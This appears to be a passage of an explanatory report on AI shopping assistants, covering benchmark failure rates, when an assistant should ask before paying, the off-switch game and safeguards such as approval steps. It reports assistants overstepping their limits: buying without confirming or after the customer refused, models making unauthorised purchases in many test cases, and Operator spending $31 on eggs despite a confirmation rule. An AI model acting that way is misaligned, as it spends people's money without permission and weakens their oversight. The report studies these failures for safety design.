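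Booking a plane ticket is much more complicated than a grid world, and the method has several weaknesses. It requires some foresight itself, because the assistant can't work out the 980 euros without reading the refund terms correctly. Doing nothing never incurs a penalty, so an assistant with a high λ lets the last seat sell out. The formula also penalizes any change, including improvements. The assistant would incur a penalty for claiming a 300-dollar refund on a television, because the user would then have more money for other things.

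The penalty can also fail to reflect harm to other people. Removing a stranger from a gym class hardly affects what the user can do with his money or time, so the penalty is close to zero unless one of the auxiliary goals depends on the stranger's place in the class.

Finally, caution costs money. The traveller pays 140 euros for the non-refundable ticket whether she flies or not. If the chance that she cancels is *p*, the refundable ticket costs her 200 − 180*p* on average, which is less than 140 only if *p* is above one third. If she cancels one trip in twenty, she would pay an average of 51 euros more per trip for the refundable ticket. An assistant with λ at 1,000 would buy it for her anyway, because the formula doesn't include her chance of cancelling.

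## How often do assistants fail in controlled tests?

Researchers can estimate how often assistants make mistakes by giving many of them the same shopping tasks and scoring every attempt. Whether a precaution is worth taking depends on that rate.

Their failure rates range from about a fifth to well over two thirds, and much of the variation comes from how they define success.

### Visa's shopping test

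On 5 November, the payments company Visa (2026) published the results of the most recent large test. It tested 22 AI models from 12 developers on 15 shopping tasks, with products such as televisions, laptops and personal care appliances. In each task, a customer makes an incomplete request, and the model has to find out the rest by talking to the customer, then decide whether to buy anything.

A run passed only if the model uncovered every requirement the designers had given the customer and made the right decision. If nothing on offer was suitable, the right decision was not to buy. A model that picked the right television without asking about the budget would still fail, because Visa wanted to exclude lucky guesses.

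In the television task, the customer wants help choosing a new TV. They mention a relative's brand recommendation and their membership with a supplier, but not their budget, their gaming needs, or the family videos that require a picture format called HDR10+. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, adds that TV shoppers' assigned needs included a 30-day return window, compatibility with a child's games console, and Dolby Vision, a rival to HDR10+.

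An assistant could easily follow the two hints it has and buy a well-reviewed set from the relative's brand at a member's discount. But some big manufacturers support only one of the two picture formats, so following the relative's advice could rule out the sets that suit this customer. The assistant can't tell this from the request and will find out only if it asks what the family watches.

Each model attempted each task three times, for 45 runs per model and 990 in total. The models passed 57.2% of all runs. One of Google's Gemini models and one of Meta's Muse models tied for first place with 82.2%, and the worst model managed 28.9%. A Claude model came third with 76%, and an OpenAI model came sixth with 64%. These gaps are smaller than they look, since first and third place differ by only three runs out of 45.

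The models were also inconsistent, passing all three attempts at a task in only 34.2% of cases. Together with the overall pass rate, this implies that about 40% of the successful runs came from a model that failed the same task on another attempt. So a friend's good experience with an assistant is weak evidence that it will do as well for someone else with the same needs.

"Almost half of test runs fail", as Visa's headline puts it, doesn't mean that almost half led to a bad purchase. The models bought something in 54% of the failed runs. As shares of all 990 runs, the results were roughly:

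- 57% passed.
- 23% failed and ended in a purchase.
- 20% failed without a purchase.

The last group wasted the customer's time but not their money. Even the 23% probably overstates the number of unsuitable products, because it includes any purchase the model made before uncovering every requirement. Some of those customers may have got a television they would have been happy with.

Visa also reports that the five models that uncovered the most needs passed 70.2% of their runs, while the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4%. Asking more questions may well lead to better purchases, but this comparison can't establish that, because uncovering every need was one of the two requirements for passing. A model that uncovered fewer needs would fail more often regardless of what it bought.

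More expensive models tended to do better, but not always. The five that cost the most to run passed 67.1% of the time, compared with 50.2% for the five cheapest.

Some of Visa's figures differ slightly between announcements. A Chinese-language report from Taiwan, 聯合新聞網's *Visa 首創「AI 智慧購物評測」 測試通過率平均僅有五成*, gives an overall pass rate of 56.6%, with three passes in 33% of cases. The pass rate differs by only about six runs, which changes nothing important but is a reason not to rely on the decimals.

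More seriously, Visa's announcement includes no score for people, although Visa invites the public to try the test. Many human shop assistants would forget to ask about HDR10+. The best models' results would look impressive if shop assistants passed 50% of the tasks, but poor if they passed 95%.

Visa also has a commercial interest in the subject. In a survey it commissioned, 23% of US consumers trusted AI to handle payments for them, and Visa says this rises to 61% when Visa secures the transaction. A test in which AI shoppers often fail supports that sales pitch. This doesn't make the results wrong, and Visa denies that they show assistants are unready for commerce. But the test didn't cover checkout, payment or placing the order, the steps that Visa's services are meant to protect, though Visa plans to add them. For now, the pass rate leaves out errors like the hotel room that Muse booked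 twice.

### Buying before checking

Two earlier tests from the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba give a better idea of where the models go wrong, though the models tested date from 2025.

*ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on a copy of a shopping site, built from real products on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese marketplace. The smallest categories each contain about 120 similar items, so many products are hard to tell apart. Human annotators wrote requests that only one product fully satisfied. In some versions of the test, the assistant received the whole request at the start. In others, a second AI model played a customer who began vaguely and revealed details only when asked. Some versions also included a customer profile with facts such as age, usual spending and favourite brands.

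GPT-5 had the best overall score, buying exactly the right product 32.7% of the time. Its score was 40.8% when it had the whole request, 29.3% when it had to ask for the details, and 24.1% when it had to combine the customer's answers with a profile. Claude 4 Sonnet, however, did better when it had to ask, scoring 38.3% compared with 30.3% when it had the whole request.

Many of the failures were near misses. GPT-5 scored 59.5% on a second measure that gave credit for each requirement met. The models often found the right kind of product at an acceptable price but missed a detail such as the size or colour. Such a mistake can be minor, as with a kettle in the wrong colour, or make the product useless, as with shoes two sizes too small.

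Wang and colleagues examined Claude 4 Sonnet's unsuccessful runs to find out what caused the failures. They drew up a list of error types by hand from a few tasks, then used GPT-5 to sort the rest. In nearly 80% of the errors at the purchase step, the assistant bought without confirming the details or after the customer had explicitly said no.

The 80% figure covers only the errors at one step of the runs that had already failed, so it doesn't mean that Claude bought without checking 80% of the time. It also combines two very different mistakes: forgetting to confirm a colour, which is careless, and buying a product that the customer has just rejected, which is clear overreach.

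The design of the test probably encouraged hasty purchases too. Every task had one right product, so declining to buy was never correct. A run ended when the assistant bought something or ran out of steps, and on the strictest measure a wrong purchase scored zero, the same as no purchase. An assistant that was still unsure near the end therefore had nothing to lose by guessing, whereas a real buyer could lose money. Visa's test handled this better by including tasks where the right answer was to buy nothing.

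The profiles also caused errors. Claude ignored some of the customer's known preferences in 55.8% of the failures that involved a profile, and read too much into them in 35.7%. For instance, if a customer usually buys from one sports brand, an assistant might refuse to consider a better shoe from another.

Assistants can also score low in an unfamiliar shop because they lack practice. Wang and colleagues trained a small model that had bought the right product in only 6.5% of its conversations with customers. After training on successful examples and then by trial and error, it scored 35.5%, higher than GPT-5 in the same conditions.

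### Knowing the preference and still getting it wrong

In *Shopping Companion*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe the second Alibaba test. They hid each customer's preferences among dozens of earlier chats with the assistant, on subjects such as Italian recipes and birthday plans. The assistant had to search these chats, work out what the customer wanted, and recommend something from a catalogue of more than 1.2 million products sold on Lazada, an online marketplace.

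Half of the tasks called for one product, and the other half for several products that together qualified for a voucher and fitted a budget. GPT-5 succeeded in 75% of the single-product tasks and 54% of the voucher tasks, an average of 64.5%. The Chinese model Kimi K2 matched it on single products but succeeded in only 14% of the voucher tasks, so an assistant that buys single products well may still fail most of the time when it has to combine products within a budget.

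Yu and colleagues also analysed 200 trial runs by GPT-5, of which 69 failed. In the two largest groups of failures, GPT-5 either recommended a product without verifying a feature the customer needed or didn't check that the products came from the same shop, as the vouchers required. In other failures, it made up customer preferences or didn't read enough of the old conversations.

The order of the work made these errors worse. GPT-5 typically looked through the old conversations during its first few steps, then spent the rest of the run searching for products. If it had misidentified what the customer wanted, it usually searched for the wrong products until the end.

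Yu and colleagues then varied how much help GPT-5 received:

| Help for GPT-5 | One product | Several products and a voucher | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with both jobs done together | 73% | 32% | 52.5% |
| A separate stage for finding preferences | 75% | 54% | 64.5% |
| The same, plus a warning if its list of preferences had gaps or errors | 78% | 59% | 68.5% |
| The same, plus which preferences it had missed or got wrong | 80% | 60% | 70.0% |
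| The relevant old conversations, supplied at the start | 85% | 73% | 79.0% |

GPT-5 failed 35.5% of the time when it had to find the relevant conversations itself, and 21% of the time when it was given them. Difficulty finding the right conversation therefore accounted for less than half of the failures. Most of the rest presumably came from choosing and checking products. The smaller differences in the table deserve less weight, since the gap between 68.5% and 70% is only three of the 200 tasks.

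GPT-5 scored about twice as high in this test as in ShopSimulator. The tasks differed in several ways, but the marking was surely part of the reason. ShopSimulator accepted only one product for each request, while Yu and colleagues accepted any product that met the customer's needs, as most real customers would.

Tests in other areas, such as the travel-planning test TREK, have produced scores in the same broad range. Alibaba.com tested 13 models on 107 tasks for merchants, such as working out the full cost of importing goods and handling disputes over returns. The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 61.7% of them, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Test Shows Where AI Agents Break Down*. These tasks are harder than buying shampoo, so the score is a poor guide to how well an assistant would shop for a household.

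### When the customer is also a machine

Testing with real customers is slow and expensive, so most of these tests use an AI model to play the customer. Roberts reports that Visa's test did this. Testers can then repeat a task exactly, but using a model can make the scores too high or too low.

A simulated customer can make the assistant look better than it is, because it remembers all its requirements and answers every question patiently. A real customer may say "just pick one" after the third question, misremember the size of the living room, or realize halfway through that they'd prefer a projector. They may also not know whether their videos need HDR10+. CoShop's simulated shoppers were also unsure about details like this, which partly explains the low scores in that test.

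But a simulated customer can also be unfairly difficult. Wang and colleagues instructed theirs to start with a vague request and give details only when the assistant asked. Most parents buying a television for a child's games console would mention the console. A real customer could also notice the wrong product before paying, which would prevent many errors that count as failures in a test.

The simulated customer also sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving an answer that contradicts its instructions. Wang and colleagues attribute less than 8% of the failures they analysed to their customer, so its mistakes don't explain the low scores. The distortion caused by their instructions to the customer is harder to measure, because a customer that follows unrealistic instructions correctly isn't making an error.

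*AgenticShop* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2026) based its tests on real Amazon customers who had written at least 100 reviews. A small OpenAI model turned each customer's purchases and reviews into a description of their tastes and a checklist covering brand, price, reviews, function, appearance, and terms such as shipping. Assistants then searched the open web for products, and another model compared the product pages with the checklist.

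Kim and colleagues concluded that current systems were still far from good enough at matching a person's tastes. The assistants had particular trouble using price and reviews, partly because they coped poorly with how web pages load or change that information. More specific requests did little to improve the match.

These customers had at least bought real products. But people who write 100 reviews are unusual, and the checklist contained a model's guesses about what mattered to them. Someone who has praised three pairs of headphones for their bass may want something different this time, perhaps a pair for a parent who is hard of hearing.

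The most realistic test used a real credit card. Around Black Friday in 2026, the advertising agency Dentsu used Muse and OpenAI's dot to buy toys, running gear and kitchen appliances from large US retailers. Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access* reports that the assistants placed 22 orders totaling $1,845.64. Twice, the final price differed from the one on the product page. The bank also flagged four transactions as possible fraud, and Dentsu's staff had to clear them by hand.

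Both assistants considered few products. When free to choose the brand, Muse looked at only one in eight of the ten cases, and the dot averaged fewer than two. Muse waited for Black Friday and paid $14.32 more than it would have midweek. Dentsu gave the dot a B+ and Muse a B−, which seems fair for assistants that mostly got the shopping done. But 22 orders are too few to estimate an error rate. If an assistant made a serious mistake in 2% of its purchases, a test of that size would show no serious mistakes about 64% of the time.

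### Four errors a year

Suppose an assistant makes 200 purchases a year for a household and gets 2% of them wrong. It would average four errors a year, usually between one and eight. The 2% is invented, because none of the tests above measures ordinary household shopping. Visa's tasks, for example, all involved needs the customer hadn't mentioned, which rarely come up in a weekly order of the same milk and bread.

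The cost of those four errors depends on which purchases they affect. In one year, the assistant might buy the wrong dishwasher tablets (6 euros), a second bag of rice (3 euros), a shampoo nobody likes (5 euros) and a phone case that doesn't fit (12 euros), for a total loss of 26 euros. In another year, it might make the first three mistakes again but book non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend (600 euros) instead of buying the wrong phone case, for a total loss of 614 euros. The assistant is right 98% of the time in both years.

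The expected loss for a year is the number of purchases of each kind, multiplied by the chance of an error and by the average cost of one, and then added up:

| Type of purchase | Number a year | Average cost of an error | Expected loss at a 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries and household goods | 180 | €8 | €28.80 |
| Clothes and gadgets | 18 | €40 | €14.40 |
| Trips | 2 | €600 | €24.00 |
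| Total | 200 | | €67.20 |

Trips make up 1% of the purchases but 36% of the expected loss. Their share of the loss is even larger if the assistant is worse at booking trips than at ordering groceries, as the harder tasks in these tests suggest it might be. With a 10% error rate for trips and 2% for everything else, the expected loss rises from 67 to 163 euros. The overall error rate rises only from 2.0% to 2.1%, which is too small a change for a test of a few hundred purchases to detect.

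A pass rate has the same weakness because it counts every failed run equally. In Visa's television task, a model fails if it exceeds the customer's budget by 400 euros, and it also fails if it buys a suitable set without asking about returns. The second mistake costs nothing if the customer keeps the television. Researchers could record how much each failure would cost to fix, including returns, replacements and the customer's time. They would have to estimate some of those costs, but a rough dollar figure would help a household more than a precise pass rate.

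These tests also don't measure whether the customer would have let the assistant pay without asking, which other researchers study separately. For example, an assistant can find the right television but buy it a week before the customer has the money.

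## When should an assistant ask before it pays?

A short question would stop an assistant from buying that television a week too early. But if the assistant asks before every purchase, the user ends up doing much of the shopping anyway.

The value of a question is the amount the user saves, on average, when the assistant chooses after hearing the answer instead of before. Suppose the assistant is choosing between the two fares from the flight example for a different traveller, who has only a backpack and doesn't mind landing late. Then the only thing that matters is the 20% chance that his trip will move to another day. If the assistant has to choose now, it buys fare A, which costs him 168 euros on average (140, or 280 if the trip moves), rather than the changeable fare B at 200.

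Now suppose it asks first, and he can find out whether the trip will move, though not yet to which day. The assistant then buys fare A if the date is firm and fare B if it isn't:

(0.8 × 140) + (0.2 × 200) = 152 euros

The answer saves him 16 euros on average, so the assistant should ask if the interruption costs him less than that. If he values his time at 18 euros an hour, he could spend 53 minutes on the question before it cost him more than the answer saves. Delay can cost more than his time, though. If he is in a meeting and fare A goes up by 20 euros before he replies, the increase alone is more than the average saving.

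Asking the same question would not help the speaker with the suitcase and no train. Fare A would cost her 235 euros even if her talk stayed on the same day, so fare B is cheaper either way. A vague answer may not help either. If the man with the backpack says the organisers seem a bit chaotic and the chance is more like 35%, fare A is still the better buy, because that is below the 43% needed to justify fare B.

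A question is worth asking only if a likely answer would change the purchase. "Do you have a suitcase?" often meets that condition. Suppose half of these travellers have a suitcase and the assistant doesn't know whether this traveller does. Fare A then costs 195.50 euros on average and fare B costs 200. If the assistant asks, it can buy fare B for travellers with a suitcase and fare A for the rest, which lowers the average to 184 euros, a saving of 11.50 euros per traveller.

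### Letting the user decide

An assistant can also propose a purchase and let the user accept or reject it. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) describes a robot, Robbie, that works for a woman named Harriet and can book her an expensive hotel but isn't sure she would want it. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses the book's figures, in which the booking's value to Harriet could be anything from −40 to +60, with every value equally likely. A negative value means she would rather not have the room.

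If Robbie books at once, the average value is the midpoint of the range:

(−40 + 60) / 2 = 10

If Robbie asks, Harriet approves the booking only if it is worth more than zero to her. The range is 100 units long and 60 of them are above zero, so she approves 60% of the time. The bookings she approves are worth between 0 and 60, or 30 on average. When she says no, the value is zero:

(0.6 × 30) + (0.4 × 0) = 18

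Asking is therefore worth 8 more than booking at once. The whole gain comes from the bad bookings she stops, which make up 40% of all bookings and would each have left her 20 worse off on average.

Neth also gives a version in which Robbie is much more confident, with values between −10 and +90. Booking at once is worth 40. Harriet would approve 90% of the time, for an average of 45, so asking is worth 40.5, only half a point more.

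The worst possible loss is four times as large in the first version as in the second, and asking is worth sixteen times as much. With a range of 100, the gain from asking is the square of the worst loss divided by 200. It grows with the square because a larger possible loss makes a bad booking both more likely and more harmful. An assistant therefore has good reason to ask about flights more readily than about dishwasher tablets, even if it is equally good at choosing both.

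Russell then accounts for Harriet's dislike of being interrupted. If an interruption makes her 2 units worse off, Robbie should ask in the first version and book at once in the second. The more Harriet dislikes questions, the more doubtful Robbie has to be before asking. Russell notes that if she strongly dislikes interruptions, she shouldn't be too surprised when Robbie sometimes does things she doesn't like.

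The gain disappears if Harriet approves everything without reading it. She then gets the same bookings as if Robbie hadn't asked, worth 10 on average, but the interruption reduces her benefit to 8.

Most users are probably somewhere in between. If Harriet reads a fraction *r* of the requests carefully and approves the rest unread, asking gains her 8*r*. That exceeds the 2 she loses to the interruption only if she reads more than a quarter of the requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of those that went beyond the task.

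### The off-switch game

Russell's hotel is a simple case of the model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which examines when a machine has a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot in the model can act, do nothing, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Rejecting a shopping assistant's proposed purchase is equivalent to pressing the switch.

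The robot wants whatever is best for the person but is unsure how much the action is worth to her. If *U* is that value, and she approves the action exactly when *U* isn't negative, the gain from asking is the smaller of two numbers:

- the chance that *U* is positive, multiplied by its average size when it is
- the chance that *U* is negative, multiplied by its average size when it is (ignoring the minus sign)

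The first number is how much better asking is than doing nothing, and the second is how much better it is than acting at once. For the hotel they are 18 and 8, so asking beats Robbie's next best option, acting at once, by 8. Neither number can be negative, so under these assumptions asking never does harm, and it is strictly better than both alternatives whenever the robot thinks *U* could be positive or negative.

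The statistician I. J. Good published a similar theorem in 1967, showing that someone who chooses rationally can't expect to do worse by getting free information before deciding. But real questions aren't free, as the backpacker's rising fare shows. Neth adds that the theorem can also fail for a machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, because such a machine may avoid information that could mislead it.

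The assumption about the user matters more. A rational user in this model knows what the purchase is worth to her and always answers accordingly, which is a lot to expect of somebody tapping a phone on a bus. So Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a user who makes mistakes, mostly about things that don't matter much. The chance that she approves an action is:

1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β))

Here β measures how error-prone she is. When β is 10, she approves about 38% of purchases that would cost her 5, but only about 2% of those that would cost her 40. When β is very large, she approves about half of purchases, whether they would help or harm her.

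A robot does better on average by acting without asking when it is fairly sure and the user is error-prone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same weakness. The extreme example in the original is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

Neth works out how few mistakes this takes. Suppose Harriet gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever the hotel is worth to her. In the version where Robbie is confident, asking is then worth:

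0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40, the value of booking at once, when ε is above 1.2%, so Robbie should stop asking if Harriet taps the wrong button more than about once in 80 times. But in the original version, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, so it remains the better choice until she gets 31% of her answers wrong.

A user's carelessness doesn't justify skipping the question. A self-driving car on a motorway can't safely do nothing while it waits for a sensible passenger, but most purchases can wait until the user has time to look. The calculation also includes only what the hotel is worth to Harriet. It leaves out that she may like the room and still object to Robbie spending her money without permission.

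Designers could make an assistant ask more often by making it less confident than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this with a robot and found that, past a certain point, the extra doubt made the robot less useful. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, so this method may work poorly for an assistant choosing from a large catalogue.

### When the assistant has no doubt

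In all these calculations, the assistant works out the value of a question from its own estimates. If those estimates leave out a need the user didn't mention, asking about it looks worthless.

For the mother at the conference, whose child has surgery on Friday morning, the assistant might estimate that the noon flight is worth between 5 and 60 euros, depending on how much she likes leaving early. Every value in that range is positive, so the gain from asking is zero and the assistant books the flight. It follows the theory correctly, but its range doesn't account for the surgery.

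Experience doesn't necessarily fix this. In one of Russell's examples, Robbie is certain that Harriet values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, but she values it at 12. The more Robbie observes, the surer it becomes that the answer is 25 cents, and eventually it stops asking even though it is still wrong. Russell's remedy is to give every logically possible preference at least a small probability, but he admits that this is hard in practice.

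For purchases, a rough estimate of what a question is worth may be enough. Suppose a company's records show that 2% of travellers have to be home by a fixed time that they didn't mention, and that missing it costs them 500 euros on average. If asking would reveal the problem, it saves an average of 10 euros per traveller, even when the assistant has no reason to suspect a deadline.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a related problem in a footnote. A robot can know exactly what a person wants and still choose something she knows to be disastrous, because she has a fact that it lacks. With purchases, the assistant often has a fact that the person lacks. The speaker knows about her suitcase, but the assistant has read the fare rules. If it asks her only to approve "flight, 140 euros", she may well say yes, since she asked for a cheap flight and this is one. The off-switch game assumes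 she can tell what the ticket is worth to her. She can't tell from that message, but she could if it also listed what fare A leaves out and what fare B costs.

The request can also help the assistant decide when to ask. Russell imagines Harriet sending Robbie, a robot, for coffee. Her request suggests that she thinks there is coffee nearby at a normal price. If the nearest cup is 200 miles away or costs $22, her assumption is wrong, and it may be better for Robbie to report back than to carry on. By this test, an assistant looking for cheap eggs should stop and report back if the bill reaches $31.

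### What people would let an assistant buy

Shimizu and colleagues tested where people want an assistant to stop. They wrote 270 cases, 180 about fashion and 90 about hotels. Each is based on a concern from real customer reviews, such as shoes that pinch or noisy rooms.

In the most favourable version of each case, the item suits the shopper's taste, the product information resolves her concern, she can return the item or cancel the room, the price is normal for her, and there is plenty of stock. Most of the other versions change one thing, such as making the item final sale, having reviewers disagree about the fit, or reducing the stock. The product and the request stay the same, so a different decision must come from the change. A few versions combine changes, such as a short flash sale on an item she can't return.

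The fifteen annotators played the shopper and chose "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically". One judged all 270 cases and the others judged 60 each, which gave 1,110 labels.

Even in the most favourable version, annotators withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 labels, choosing "confirm first" 33 times and "don't buy" 4 times. Two of the annotators helped write the study, but without their labels the share is still 25 of 45. Across all the cases, annotators allowed automatic purchase for 50% of hotel bookings and 25% of fashion items.

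The value of a question might explain some of these refusals, but probably not all. When the product fits, the price is fine and returns are allowed, a purchase can't go very wrong. Perhaps the annotators wanted to approve the purchase simply because it was their money, or perhaps people are more cautious when they read about an imaginary purchase than when they are busy.

Annotators agreed most on final sales, where two people judging the same sale gave the same answer 71% of the time. Nearly all of them wanted to confirm first. That preference makes sense because a question is worth more when the item can't be returned. In the study, returning an item costs about $8 in postage. If a $50 hoodie has a 10% chance of being wrong in a way the shopper would catch if asked, a question about it is worth about 80 cents when she can return it and $5 when she can't.

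On other matters, the annotators hardly agreed. When the item was a poor match for the shopper's taste, two annotators gave the same answer 34% of the time, about as often as if they had picked randomly from the three options. Overall agreement was about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shimizu and colleagues argue that people really do differ, because an annotator's answers in some cases helped predict their answers in others. But no annotator saw the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may just come from individuals whose answers vary from day to day.

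### What the models bought

Shimizu and colleagues gave similar information to sixteen language models from four vendors. They told the models in the instructions that the user had delegated the purchase, wanted it completed and didn't want to be disturbed unless truly necessary.

In cases where an annotator had chosen "don't buy" or "confirm first", the models bought anyway between 39% and 87% of the time. The researchers then wrote each annotator a short personal policy, derived from that person's own labels, with rules such as asking first when an item can't be returned. With the policy in their instructions, the models made between 11% and 48% of the unauthorised purchases. All sixteen improved:

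| Model | Unauthorised purchases made | With the personal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 39% | 20% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 20% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

Without the policy, the models asked for confirmation in 4% of cases, while people wanted to be asked in 50%. The policy raised the models' figure to 32%. It also made them miss more purchases that the annotator would have allowed (36%, up from 15%), so some of the improvement came from buying less in general.

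The instructions partly explain the high rates in the middle column. A human assistant told that the boss wanted the shopping finished without interruptions might also buy the shoes. But companies do sell these assistants as a way to avoid interruptions, and the researchers needed a firm instruction because models that were only asked for suggestions never bought anything. The rates in the right-hand column probably look better than they would in practice, because the researchers derived each policy from the same cases they used to test it. They measured whether a model follows a good policy, and a policy for next month's purchases would fit less well.

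The models responded to some warning signs but not others. When the price was 20% above the shopper's stated limit, they went ahead with the purchase in only 0.4% of cases. When it was below the limit, the price didn't affect most models' decisions unless the instructions told them to be careful. The models went ahead 89% of the time even when told that an item was a poor match for the shopper's taste.

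To see how much the wording mattered, Shimizu and colleagues tried five standing instructions. The most cautious told the assistant to ask if there was any doubt, and the most permissive told it to buy the best match and "don't bother checking with me". The table shows how often the models held back from buying:

| Problem with the purchase | Most cautious instruction | Most permissive instruction |
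|---|---|---|
| Clothes: information missing or contradictory | 100% | 60% |
| Hotels: information missing or contradictory | 98% | 59% |
| Clothes: final sale | 92% | 17% |
| Hotels: non-refundable | 81% | 10% |

Caution about weak information fell by about 40 points, while caution about non-refundable hotels almost vanished. Caution about non-refundable purchases should have fallen less, because people agreed most strongly that they wanted to be asked before a final sale, and a question tends to be most useful before a non-refundable booking. The assistant also doesn't have to infer whether a purchase is refundable, because the shop states its refund terms.

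A user who says "don't bother checking with me" has arguably accepted the risk, but she is probably thinking of ordinary purchases. Similarly, Matt Robb was probably thinking of ordinary messages to buyers when he chose "Allow Always" for them.

### Checking the evidence separately

In 60% of the cases where a model made a purchase on weak information, it had recorded that the information was missing or contradictory. Software could have used that record to block those purchases, but not the other 40%.

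Shimizu and colleagues therefore added a second, cheaper model. Before a purchase goes through, this model receives only the shopper's known concern and the product information, and judges whether the information settles the concern. If it doesn't, the software replaces the purchase with a request to confirm. The second model doesn't receive the user's standing instruction not to bother her, so that instruction can't accidentally weaken the check.

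The check caught every purchase based on weak information, across all sixteen models and all five instructions. Under the most permissive instruction, it produced 181 requests for confirmation, compared with 657 if the assistant had asked before every purchase. When the information was complete, the check triggered an unnecessary request about 2% of the time.

These results are almost too good, partly because the researchers created the weak cases by removing or contradicting the relevant information, which makes the gap easy to find. A real product page might have "true to size" in one review, "runs small" in another, and a different model of the shoe in a third. The researchers also applied the check only to decisions they had already recorded, not in a live shop, and they call it a proof of concept.

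The most cautious instruction also stopped every purchase based on weak information, without a second model. But under it, the models went ahead in only 34% of the most favourable fashion cases, which Shimizu and colleagues count as too cautious. That rate was not far from what the annotators wanted, since they allowed an automatic purchase in only 26 of the 63 labels (41%) for the most favourable cases.

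The check covers less than its perfect score might suggest. It doesn't account for refunds, so a non-refundable hotel passes if many reviews praise its quiet rooms. It also tests only for the concern shown in the shopper's history. If she complains about noise in every review, it will check for noise, but it won't catch a booking for the wrong weekend.

### Learning where one person draws the line

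Because people disagreed so much, Shimizu and colleagues also tried to predict each annotator's limits from that person's earlier answers. Trained on 30 to 40 answers, a simple statistical model was typically 79% accurate at predicting whether the person would allow an automatic purchase. Its accuracy ranged from 61% to 93% across annotators.

In a separate comparison, learning from a person's own answers gave 82% accuracy, while the best single combination of language model and standing instruction gave 72%. Choosing a better model and wording therefore doesn't fully substitute for knowing the person. But always guessing that person's most common answer was already right 68% of the time, so a fair amount of the accuracy comes from knowing whether they are generally cautious.

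Each of the thirty or forty answers interrupts the user. At 20 seconds each, they would take about 10 to 13 minutes in total, which is reasonable for somebody who shops through an assistant every week. The assistant could collect the answers from ordinary confirmations, as long as the user reads what she is confirming. If she approves everything unread, the assistant will wrongly learn that she is willing to buy anything.

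What an assistant learns from clothing purchases may not help it with hotel bookings. For the annotator who judged all 270 cases, a model trained on one type of purchase predicted the right one of the three answers 83% to 91% of the time for that type, but only 31% to 32% of the time for the other, slightly below the 33% expected from random guessing. These results come from one person, who is also a study author, but they suggest that an assistant shouldn't treat months of approved clothing purchases as permission to book a hotel room.

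These figures come from annotators judging short descriptions of hypothetical purchases, not from customers spending their own money. The annotators were drawn from the researchers' own professional and academic circle. The researchers claim only to show which factors matter and in which direction, and don't present the percentages as real-world rates. They work at ZOZO Research, part of the Japanese online fashion retailer ZOZO, which has an interest in assistants that buy clothes. The main finding shows little sign of that interest, since a retailer would presumably prefer customers who don't need to be asked.

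## Do approval steps, standing rules and spending limits stop costly errors?

Left to decide for themselves when to ask, the sixteen models in the shopping study often bought things people hadn't authorised. Companies therefore add safeguards that depend less on the model's judgement. Each one stops some of the five kinds of error and lets others through:

| Safeguard | Execution error | Broken constraint | Omitted need | Overreach | Harm to other people |
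|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before payment | If the summary shows it | If the summary shows it | Rarely | Yes, if the user reads the request | Rarely |
| Standing rules | Rarely | If there is a rule for it | Only needs that recur | "Never" rules do | If there is a rule for it |
| Spending limit | Duplicates and large overcharges | Budgets only | No | Large purchases only | No |
| Signed record of permission | If somebody checks it before payment | If somebody checks it before payment | No | If somebody checks it before payment | No |
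| Purchase the user can undo | If noticed in time | If noticed in time | If noticed in time | If noticed in time | Rarely |

### Approval steps

In January 2025, OpenAI tested Operator, the assistant that soon afterwards bought the $31 eggs, before adding safeguards. The 100 test tasks were like those OpenAI expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the product's tests and safeguards, reports 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were more serious: an email to the wrong person, two batches of email labels removed by mistake, the wrong item in a food order, and a reminder to take medication on the wrong date.

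OpenAI then trained Operator to ask for confirmation before steps such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Across 607 test tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have, on average. OpenAI estimated that these confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

That estimate makes sense only if users catch nearly every mistake they are asked about. If they do, about one of the 13 errors gets through. But in Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action stopped only 60% of those that went beyond the task. If Operator's users caught mistakes at the same rate, about six errors would get through:

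13 × (1 − 0.92 × 0.6) = 5.8

The 60% is a rough stand-in, because Yan's participants were judging unrequested actions and not wrong dates or addresses.

The egg order belongs with the 8% of cases in which Operator didn't ask for confirmation. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, Operator spent $31.43 despite the rule requiring it to confirm purchases, and OpenAI acknowledged the failure.

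Later assistants ask more reliably before they pay. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported that Operator's successor asked for confirmation before 100% of financial transactions and 91% of relevant actions overall, and that the 91% was an underestimate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 0.98 for financial transactions and 0.93 for confirmations in general. Three of the four earlier models in the same table had a perfect score for transactions. If 0.98 means that Sol asks 98% of the time, a household that makes 200 purchases a year would have about four made without its approval.

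OpenAI has since published a harder test. It put models in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, and measured how often they made unauthorised transactions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares each model with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of written instructions on when to ask:

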